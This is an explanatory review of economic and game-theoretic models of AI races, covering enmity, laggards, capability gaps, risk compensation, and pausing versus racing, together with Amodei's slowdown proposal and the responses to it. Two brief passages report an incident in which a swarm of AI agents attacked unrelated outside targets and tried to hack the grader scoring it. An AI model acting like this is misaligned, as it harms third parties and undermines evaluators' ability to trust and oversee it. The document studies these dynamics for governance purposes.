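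Tan assumes that both rivals would suffer the same loss, but the cancellation doesn't depend on that. Each player compares its own loss if it deploys with its own loss if its rival does. A rich country might lose five times as much as a poor one, but its loss would still cancel because it would be the same whichever country deployed. In this model, having more to lose doesn't make a rival more careful. A player has a reason to be more careful only if it would lose more from a disaster it caused than from one its rival caused. Tan proposes to create such a difference by making developers put up money that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

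The cancellation fails when the players differ in safety. If one player's AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe and the other's 80 percent, the safer player gains an extra $900 billion from deploying first at *D* = $9 trillion, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium, and warns that it speeds up the race when each player thinks it is the safer one. But by the same formula, a player that knows it is less safe should let its rival deploy first. Deploying first would leave it $590 billion worse off, and a bigger disaster would give it even more reason to wait.

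Tan also expects a capability gap to change the result, because a leader that can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time will wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. Suppose another year of safety research would reduce the risk of the $9 trillion disaster from 10 to 3.7 percent. A leader that can safely take that year turns an expected loss of $540 billion into an expected gain of about $60 billion, but a leader that is only a week ahead can't wait that long. Armstrong and colleagues find the same advantage in a wide gap, although their argument is different.

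In both models, sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to deploy first. If the second player received 40 percent of the AGI's value, deploying first would become attractive at $500 billion instead of $100 billion. With an equal split, going first would have no advantage.

Tan's argument is weakest where it omits a third option, in which nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth zero, it beats both options in the table, and a player that trusted its rival to wait would also wait. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal, because it determines how much both players gain from restraint. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the RAND Corporation, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way each side assumes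 the other will accelerate. This may describe the rivals' fears accurately, but it assumes the pessimism that Tan's model is supposed to explain.

### The assumptions behind the parity result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that undercuts its rival on safety never faces retaliation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously as safety research advances. The firms may race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but there is no equilibrium in which they do when the risk is high, even though a disaster would hit both firms, as it does in Tan's model. Close rivals that can observe and respond to each other may therefore restrain themselves in the cases where a one-time decision would lead them to cut safety most.

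The formula Δ/*e* also requires both teams to know the gap between them. If the leader doesn't know the gap, it can't tell how much safety it can maintain and still win. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI developers don't stop when a rival releases a system first, and a losing system may be dangerous too. Suppose instead that either of two equal teams can cause the disaster, and their enmity is 0.5. They still cut safety to get ahead of each other, but only down to a safety level of 0.5. Below that, each team would do better to lose with a perfectly safe system than to win with one slightly more dangerous than its rival's. At that level they have a 25 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with none in the original model.

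## When the rival behind takes the greater risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the higher score always wins, so a competitor far enough behind prefers to lose safely, and the leader can be careful. Stafford and colleagues' model can reverse this result because a weaker technology sometimes wins, so a state that is behind can gamble on a system it barely understands. The states in this model differ in technical knowledge, so a larger economy would matter only if it helped a state acquire that knowledge.

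### A race with three levels of knowledge

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would bring a lasting military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period a state either waits or deploys. At level 2 it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. At level 1 it can deploy only the weaker version, which is at the limit of its knowledge. After each period, both states have the same chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 understands the technology completely and can deploy it without risk.

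Full deployment, at the limit of a state's knowledge, causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Partial deployment, one level below that limit, has a smaller risk, δ₁. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, for instance because a new weapon doesn't work, and then the race continues. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity *e* is below 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

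To illustrate their main result, Stafford and colleagues set δ₀ at 11 percent, δ₁ at 1 percent and the chance of moving up a level at 1 percent per period. An attempt with the more powerful version fails harmlessly 75 percent of the time. Their other assumptions then require that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, in victory or disaster, between 11 and 15 percent of the time. The table uses 14 percent and shows the outcomes when a state makes its attempt.

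| Attempt | Disaster | Victory | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard (level 1), weaker version | 11% | 3% | 86% |
| State at level 2, weaker version | 1% | 13% | 86% |
| State at level 2, more powerful version | 11% | 14% | 75% |

A sufficiently hostile laggard will try to win the race even though its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to succeed.

### When a laggard prefers to gamble

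Suppose first that both states are at level 2 and wait for level 3. Each has an even chance of winning, so waiting costs each an expected *e*/2. Let *w* be the probability that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race (0.14 in the table). By deploying that version, a state escapes the cost of waiting with probability *w*, but it causes a disaster with probability δ₁. This is worthwhile only if

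*w* × *e*/2 > δ₁, or equivalently *ew* > 2δ₁.

A laggard expects to lose more by waiting, because its rival will probably win, but deploying also carries the full risk δ₀. It deploys if *w* times its expected loss from waiting is greater than δ₀. Suppose *w* is 0.14 and δ₀ is 0.11. With an enmity of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.88, and the laggard deploys because 0.14 × 0.88 = 0.123. With an enmity of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.52, and the laggard waits because 0.14 × 0.52 = 0.073.

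Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome has this pattern if partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough:

- If *ew* is no more than 2δ₁, nobody deploys before level 3, and there is no risk.
- If *ew* is between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold τ, tied states deploy the weaker version but a laggard waits. A tie is then riskier than a gap.
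- If *ew* is above τ, the laggard deploys too, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

Working through the model with the values above gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity *e* | *ew* | Risk with one state behind | Risk once it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 41% | 6.8% |

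The switch comes at an enmity of about 0.79. Below that level, the risk at most doubles when the laggard catches up, and at an enmity of 0.5 it barely changes, because the leader is already deploying its weaker version. Above 0.79, the risk falls to a sixth of its previous level when the laggard catches up. In this example, a hostile laggard is therefore much more dangerous than parity.

The laggard gains little from taking this risk. When enmity is 0.9 and the laggard waits, the leader wins 91 percent of the time, the laggard wins 2.5 percent, and 7 percent of races end in disaster. If the laggard deploys, the leader wins 48 percent of the time, the laggard wins 11 percent, and 41 percent of races end in disaster. The laggard's expected payoff improves only from −0.88 to −0.84, while the leader's falls from −0.09 to −0.51. Most of the added disasters replace defeats, and a laggard with this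 much enmity considers a disaster only slightly worse than a defeat.

These are also best cases, because when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues always report the safest. They find that states with a moderate incentive to take risks may hold back only if each expects the other to do so, and real rivals may not expect this of each other.

### What happens as a smaller rival catches up

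A laggard with almost no chance of success waits instead of gambling. If *w* were 0.12 instead of 0.14, the laggard's attempts would succeed only 1 percent of the time, and it would wait even with an enmity of 0.9, so the risk would be about 8 percent. As a hostile laggard improves, the risk can therefore start at 8 percent, jump to 41 percent when its technology becomes just good enough to gamble on, and drop to 7 percent when it catches up. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly conclude that catching up is harmless.

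We can't tell where a rival is on this path from its relative economic size. If its computing power puts it about six months behind, it could be hopeless or dangerous, depending on whether a system that far behind the best can still win. That probably differs between, say, a cyberattack and a lasting economic advantage, and nobody has measured *w* for AI.

A laggard also has less reason to gamble when it may soon catch up. If both states had a 20 percent chance of moving up each period instead of 1 percent, the laggard with an enmity of 0.9 would wait, and the risk would fall from 41 percent to about 3 percent. This suggests that a small but fast-growing rival could be more patient than one that expects to stay behind, but the model doesn't cover that case because both states always learn at the same speed.

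Stafford and colleagues check whether the result survives several changes to the model. In one version, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their example is the US military's rapid switch from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Leaders in this version have one less reason to hurry, because they don't need to win before the laggard causes a disaster for everyone, but a gap is still riskier than a tie under the same conditions. In another version, some risk remains even at the highest level of knowledge. A large gap is then more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity is high and the weaker technology works fairly well. If enmity is low or the weaker technology works poorly, a large gap is the safest situation.

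With three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or *w* is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. This makes it hard to judge a race's safety from the gap between the top two alone, since the third state may be the one with a reason to gamble.

The result depends more on how the race ends. In the model, a laggard can win at any moment, however far ahead its rival is. If the race ended once the leader was far enough ahead, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point, when a little extra speed could decide the race. A leader close to winning would then be as much of a concern as a desperate laggard.

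### Changing the gap on purpose

Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might reduce the risk by helping a hostile laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they warn against reading their results as a general case for either, and think that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particular technology, may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, while changing the gap can increase or reduce it. Helping a laggard is especially hazardous if the help stops halfway, because it may enable a rival that had no hope of winning to compete.

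Aid could also come with conditions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race tends to fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to keep their word. Stafford and Trager find that when even small advances are valuable and the prize for winning is large, this bargain can prevent a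 race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

Gan considers a more extreme way to close gaps, in which every AI lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Unlike a one-time catch-up, this prevents any lab from opening a new gap. Because each discovery moves all labs forward, each lab also bears the whole danger that its research adds. In Gan's model, the labs slow to the pace they would choose jointly, and the most dangerous phase of development takes 69 months instead of 18. Gan notes that real releases are less effective because labs publish late and keep some of their research private.

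### Why a safer technology can make the race riskier

Making a dangerous technology safer also makes it more tempting to deploy, so it may not stop a laggard from gambling with it. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues show that this effect can outweigh the direct benefit. In their example, partial deployment causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. The weaker version ends the race 50 percent of the time and the more powerful one 95 percent, and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level each period. Suppose one state is ahead and researchers reduce full deployment's risk of disaster from 22 to 16 percent. The table gives the resulting chance that the race ends in disaster.

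| Risk of full deployment | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |

At an enmity of 0.3, both states wait when full deployment carries a 22 percent risk, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If safety research lowers that risk to 16 percent, the leader, the laggard and tied states all deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total risk more than quadruples. Even if the research lowered the risk of full deployment to just above 5 percent, the total risk would still be slightly higher than without the research. At an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy fully even at 22 percent, so the same research cannot make them less cautious, and it reduces the total risk.

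Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals that are only mildly hostile and still holding back. Stafford and colleagues think fully autonomous weapons could be such a case. Major powers have not fielded them for fear of terrible mistakes, but might do so if the weapons became somewhat safer while remaining dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose that version instead.

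This effect can occur without competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. If *C* is the system's capability and *S* the amount of safety work, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where e is about 2.718. The lab gets *C* + *k* if it avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, so *k* is what it gets if it deploys no system. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no system if *S* is smaller than *k*. When *k* is positive, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 100 percent at *S* = *k* to 61 percent at *S* = 2*k*, and approaches 37 percent as safety work increases further.

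This version exaggerates the effect because it puts no limit on what the lab can gain from more capability. The post contrasts this with the history of aircraft. Early safety improvements led to more crashes, since hardly anyone would have flown in the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight far safer, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether developers are currently holding back. One commenter on the post doubts that they are, in which case safety work simply lowers the risk. The post's author agrees that there is little restraint now but expects that this may change. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model, which the group built with Robert Trager, one of Stafford's coauthors. In it, competitors use up some or all of the benefit of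 a safety breakthrough by deploying riskier systems. The group considers an increase in total risk possible but highly unlikely in practice, because in that model it requires quite restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the benefit is therefore the safer prediction. The quadrupling above is best read as a warning about what can happen near the point where cautious rivals change their minds.

### When it pays to let a rival go first

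A laggard may also prefer to wait and see what happens to the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, while private tests miss some dangers. The firms' systems are similar, so each firm can learn something about its own system from the other's release. But the firm that goes first keeps a larger share of the market.

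Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 62 percent chance that both are unsafe. A safe system earns $1 billion per period across the whole market. An unsafe one costs $1 billion in damages, which the two firms split if they release together. Private tests detect 65 percent of unsafe systems. A firm that deploys first keeps 75 percent of the market if its rival enters later. The table shows each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

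| | B deploys now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys now | A 70, B 70 | A 45, B 95 |
| A waits | A 95, B 45 | A 11, B 11 |

A does better by waiting if B deploys (95 against 70) and by deploying if B waits (45 against 11). So one firm deploys first and the other follows, earning about twice as much. The follower gets only a quarter of the market, but it never pays for a disaster because it enters only after seeing that the system is safe.

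The incentive to wait disappears when the danger is lower or going first is worth more. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm whose rival deploys will also deploy if the chance that the systems are unsafe is below 60 percent. This can produce a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy early even though both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues find that a larger first-mover advantage makes such a race more likely. For a given advantage, as the danger grows, the race can give way first to firms holding back in the hope of learning from each other, and then to neither firm deploying early.

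The firms in this model are identical and either could have gone first, so the follower is not a true laggard. Still, the comparison shows that a laggard will be patient only if it expects a worthwhile share of the market after the leader's release and can survive the leader's mistakes and learn from them. Both conditions are plausible for a company selling a chatbot, which can withdraw a faulty product and try again. Neither holds in Stafford and colleagues' race, because the first success ends the competition and a disaster would destroy the laggard as well as the leader.

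Economic size can matter here because a firm with little capital may go bankrupt before it has paid damages in full, so it has less to lose from deploying an unsafe system. If one of the firms in the example could pay only half the damages it caused, it would deploy alongside its rival whenever the chance of an unsafe system was below 75 percent, rather than 60 percent. Of two equally capable firms, the poorer one would then be more willing to take the risk.

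## What a leader does with its lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety, because it gains nothing from winning by more than it has to. A real leader can also use its lead to earn more money or get further ahead. Nearly everyone who has written about this choice means a lead in capability. Economic size matters only by adding to capability or by affecting how long a rival can wait.

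### The argument that a lead buys time

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for years that the United States should get ahead of China and use part of its lead for safety. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost, Amodei wrote an essay, reproduced on a forum as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's success made controls on chip exports to China even more important. About a week later, in an interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, then discussed how the country could reduce the risks and stay in front. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) proposes using export controls to create a "security buffer" that gives safety research time to advance.

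By September 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader scoring it. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The proposal has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

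Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, which is too short for a slowdown of a year or two. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from distilling American models (training new models on their answers). Even that lead may be too short, since Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement.

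A leader that uses up its whole lead ends up level with its rival. If its systems are still unsafe by then, it is in the position that Armstrong and colleagues consider most dangerous. The lead makes AI safer only if the safety work is finished, or an agreement is in place, before the lead runs out.

### Whether a leader would spend it

A leader may prefer to keep its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes its safety practices will spread to other companies as they compete for staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works better when Anthropic is in front, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. If so, some leaders do give up part of their lead, but this is the company's own account, and it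 leaves unclear how much of the lead Anthropic kept.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf doesn't think this makes the company's concern insincere. But a slowdown that preserves the current gaps between companies benefits the leader most, whatever its motives. In his September essay, Amodei presents preserving these gaps as a benefit, promising time for safety work without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or the American lead.

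China has less reason to welcome the plan, which also called for Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response of China's commerce ministry. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation on safety while trying to hold the country back. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that a large lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety.

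Bauschard adds that a big American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Stafford and colleagues' hostile laggard takes the same kind of gamble, but by deploying an unsafe system instead of attacking its rival. In both cases, the leader has to consider how its rival will respond to its lead.

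Roussel and colleagues credit another criticism to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which challenges the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If it wouldn't, a leader risks less by slowing down, but it also had less reason to build the lead in the first place. A further criticism comes from Katzke and Futerman, who, as Roussel and colleagues summarize them, see the race as a problem of trust. Both states would be better off holding back, but each races because it expects the other to. In that case a longer lead does little good unless the leader uses the time to convince its rival that it will hold back.

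### When slowing down is an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh work out when a leader would slow down out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant rate below that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more capable system is above the threshold, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the existing system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

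A firm that races always develops at the maximum speed, while one that paces moves along the threshold only as fast as safety advances, which carries no risk. A firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time.

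The unit of time is arbitrary, so suppose it is ten years. A firm's own racing then adds 20 percent a year to its profits, its rival's racing takes away 10 percent a year, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If a firm slows from full speed to the speed of safety, it gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets 5 points back. Slowing down alone therefore costs 10 points and slowing down together costs 5, and the benefit in both cases is the hazard avoided. Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs are these two costs:

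slowing together: (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5

slowing alone: (1 − *g*)α = 1.

They compare the cutoffs with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing exactly as profitable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
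| Above 1 | Above 10% | Only pacing |

In the middle region, each firm would slow down if its rival did, but not otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9. If both firms race from the threshold, the chance of a disaster is 33 percent within five years and 80 percent within ten. Each firm would earn 16 percent more if both slowed down, but racing is still an equilibrium.

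To see why, suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold and one year of full-speed development ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival races, it can develop safely for two years before the rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too, and it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. If the rival instead slows down after catching up, the leader earns 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do then.

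A higher hazard can make the slowdown worthwhile even against a rival that never slows. At an effective hazard of 1.1, the leader earns 0.327 by slowing for two years and 0.323 by racing throughout.

### When a leader waits for the laggard

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops or slows until the laggard catches up. The laggard always develops at full speed until then, because its progress adds no risk while the leader has the more capable system. Once they are level, both pace.

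A leader with a longer lead has to wait longer. The table uses the same values, with an effective hazard of 0.9, and the assumption that the laggard slows down once it catches up. Leads are in years of full-speed development.

| Leader's lead | Value of waiting | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 2 years | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 3 years | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 5 years | 0.337 | 0.345 |

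A leader that is more than about 2.9 years ahead does better to race forever. It would have to wait almost six years for its rival, and its profits wouldn't grow in that time because the laggard's progress would cancel out the gains from its own. So a bigger lead makes this leader less careful, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues find. In their model, the race ends when one team wins, so any lead beyond what is needed to win is useful only as time for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competition never ends, and the leader keeps earning money from all of its lead. Companies that sell AI products are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a state that expects one decisive breakthrough is closer to Armstrong and colleagues'.

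The hazard limits this effect. If it is above the upper cutoff, waiting beats endless racing however long the lead is.

The leader's choice also depends on how far it is from the threshold. When safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean years of lost growth while its existing system remained dangerous. When safety is closer, the leader pauses until safety or the laggard catches up. Sometimes it does best to race a little further before pausing. A slowdown that would have benefited the leader early on may therefore no longer be in its interest once it has raced far enough ahead of safety.

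This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope of slowing down without losing the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gives up its lead for safety, and its rival cooperates only once they are level. Under a plan that preserves the gap, the laggard would have to slow down even though, in the model, this would not reduce risk, and it would still earn the lower profits. Such a plan might still work if someone compensated or forced the laggard, but self-interest alone wouldn't produce it in this model.

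Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 90 percent of the maximum speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 1 and 2 percent, because firms would barely have to slow down to match it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research can lead cautious states to deploy. Here it gives firms less reason to race, because they can move forward with the research instead of deciding once whether to take a risk.

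A patient firm also has more reason to pace itself when the hazard grows with the distance from safety, because the greatest danger comes later. This is one way economic size could matter between equally capable firms. A company that must show quick results to raise its next round of funding may care less about a disaster in five years than a company with a large income from other products. Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms are equally patient, so they don't test this.

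### Hidden progress

A leader can respond to a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing, and developers often have internal systems that are ahead of the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race in secret for the length of the lag. With the values above, a year of secrecy gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed development. Even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, it never catches up if both race at the same speed.

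Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. Suppose the hazard is constant at any distance above the threshold. At 6 percent a year, just above the lower cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is shorter than about ten months. The limit rises to two years at 7 percent and six years at 9 percent. Pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is below 5 percent, and it is an equilibrium at every lag if the hazard is above 10 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

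Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by giving an evaluator such as METR a permanent place inside the company. Amodei's first step therefore has a purpose beyond checking safety practices, because a rival that trusts the evaluators doesn't need to race as a precaution. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that evaluators had begun work. A company that does this alone still has no such reassurance about its rivals, so the full benefit requires them to follow.

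In the model, a system can do no harm before deployment, which makes secrecy look somewhat safer than it is. The agents in the OpenAI incident attacked outside targets while trying to tamper with their own evaluation, which suggests that systems can be dangerous before deployment.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that doesn't

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the capability gap Δ includes GDP, so a state that grows richer moves ahead even if its research does not advance. GDP matters only through Δ, so a lead has the same effect on choices whether it comes from wealth or from a breakthrough.

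Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that paused has none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *e*, and a disaster −*C*. Roussel and colleagues call *e* the winner's advantage, but it plays the same role as enmity. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, with 1/σ in place of *m*. A small σ, meaning little uncertainty about the technology, therefore has the same effect as high decisiveness. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in performance, enough to cancel a lead of that size.

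The table applies their formulas with *e* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values they use for two well-informed enemies.

| Cost of disaster *C* | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

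Roussel and colleagues associate racing with near-parity, where a little extra speed can decide who wins. Their formulas support this more strongly for a small gap than for exact parity. Two exactly equal states are certain to race only if *C* is below 1.6. Above that, a mutual pause is also an equilibrium, although each state has to trust the other. At a gap of 0.13, both are certain to race up to a *C* of 3.1, because the laggard is too far behind to accept a mutual pause and the leader isn't far enough ahead to risk pausing alone.

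At a larger gap, the leader can pause by itself. Roussel and colleagues call the result subversion, because the laggard uses the leader's caution to try to overtake it. Subversion is still safer than both racing. With *C* = 2, the chance of a disaster is 15 percent at a gap of 0.1, 6 percent at 0.2 and 3 percent at 0.3. The risk falls because the laggard wins less often as the gap grows, although it is just as reckless.

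### How much depends on the 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But these surveys cover the risk from advanced AI in general, while the model uses the additional risk from racing instead of pausing. That risk could be much smaller if some of the danger remains after a pause, or larger if racing states abandon most of their precautions.

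The next table changes only this risk.

| Risk from racing | At parity, both are certain to race if *C* is below | At a gap of 0.2, leader pauses and laggard races if *C* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.5 and 5.9 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.4 and 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | Never |

The prediction that equal states race if they don't fear a disaster enough still holds, although how much fear is enough varies almost fivefold. The prediction that a leader pauses is less robust, because it depends on how much speed the laggard can gain by taking risks. In this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster by the same amount. At a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 82 percent of the time if racing carries a 5 percent risk, but only 62 percent of the time at 15 percent and 27 percent at 30 percent. At 30 percent, the leader is willing to pause while the laggard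 races only if it fears a disaster so much that the laggard would pause too.

The cost of disaster, *C*, matters just as much. With the original 15 percent and a gap of 0.2, raising *C* from 1 to 2 makes the leader pause, and raising it to 5 makes both states pause. Nobody can measure *C*, because that would mean comparing a catastrophe with the difference between winning and losing a geopolitical contest. Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see it as higher. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and a poll from the same year in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity.

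This evidence shows growing concern, but people can become more concerned because they think a disaster is more likely, without changing their view of how bad it would be. In the model, that would change the risk but not *C*. It is also unclear how much public concern influences a government that believes it is about to lose.

Reducing enmity (*e*) would also help. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states are certain to race only when *C* is below 0.8, instead of below 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect.

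### Agreements between unequal rivals

Both rivals have to agree to a mutual pause, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the laggard is harder to persuade. At a gap of 0.2, the leader will join whatever the harm from a disaster (*C*), while the laggard will join only if *C* is at least 3.6. The RAND race model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon may have a similar implication. In that model, restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. If unequal rivals each have to meet this condition, restraint depends on whichever has more to gain from going first or less to lose in a disaster.

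Roussel and colleagues add that the RAND model accounts for what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI, and for their beliefs about AGI's costs and timing. Relative economic size would most plausibly matter through those early earnings. A country with many industries ready to use AI might keep developing AI quickly even if it didn't expect to win the race.

Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact would give the laggard a reason to accept, but it can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A leader that first widens its lead to negotiate from strength could therefore make the pact unworkable. A wider lead gives the leader more to share, but it also weakens the laggard's threat to resume the race, and the pact depends on that threat.

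## How total resources and their division change safety spending

In most of the models so far, money matters only because it buys capability. But a developer also has to divide its money between capability and safety, because a chip training the next model can't also be testing the current one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from this division.

### Many firms and one pool of money

They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed, and that the effect of bigger budgets on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI, and more money per firm can make AGI safer. Above it, more money makes AGI more dangerous, and AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school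 where she works. The other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

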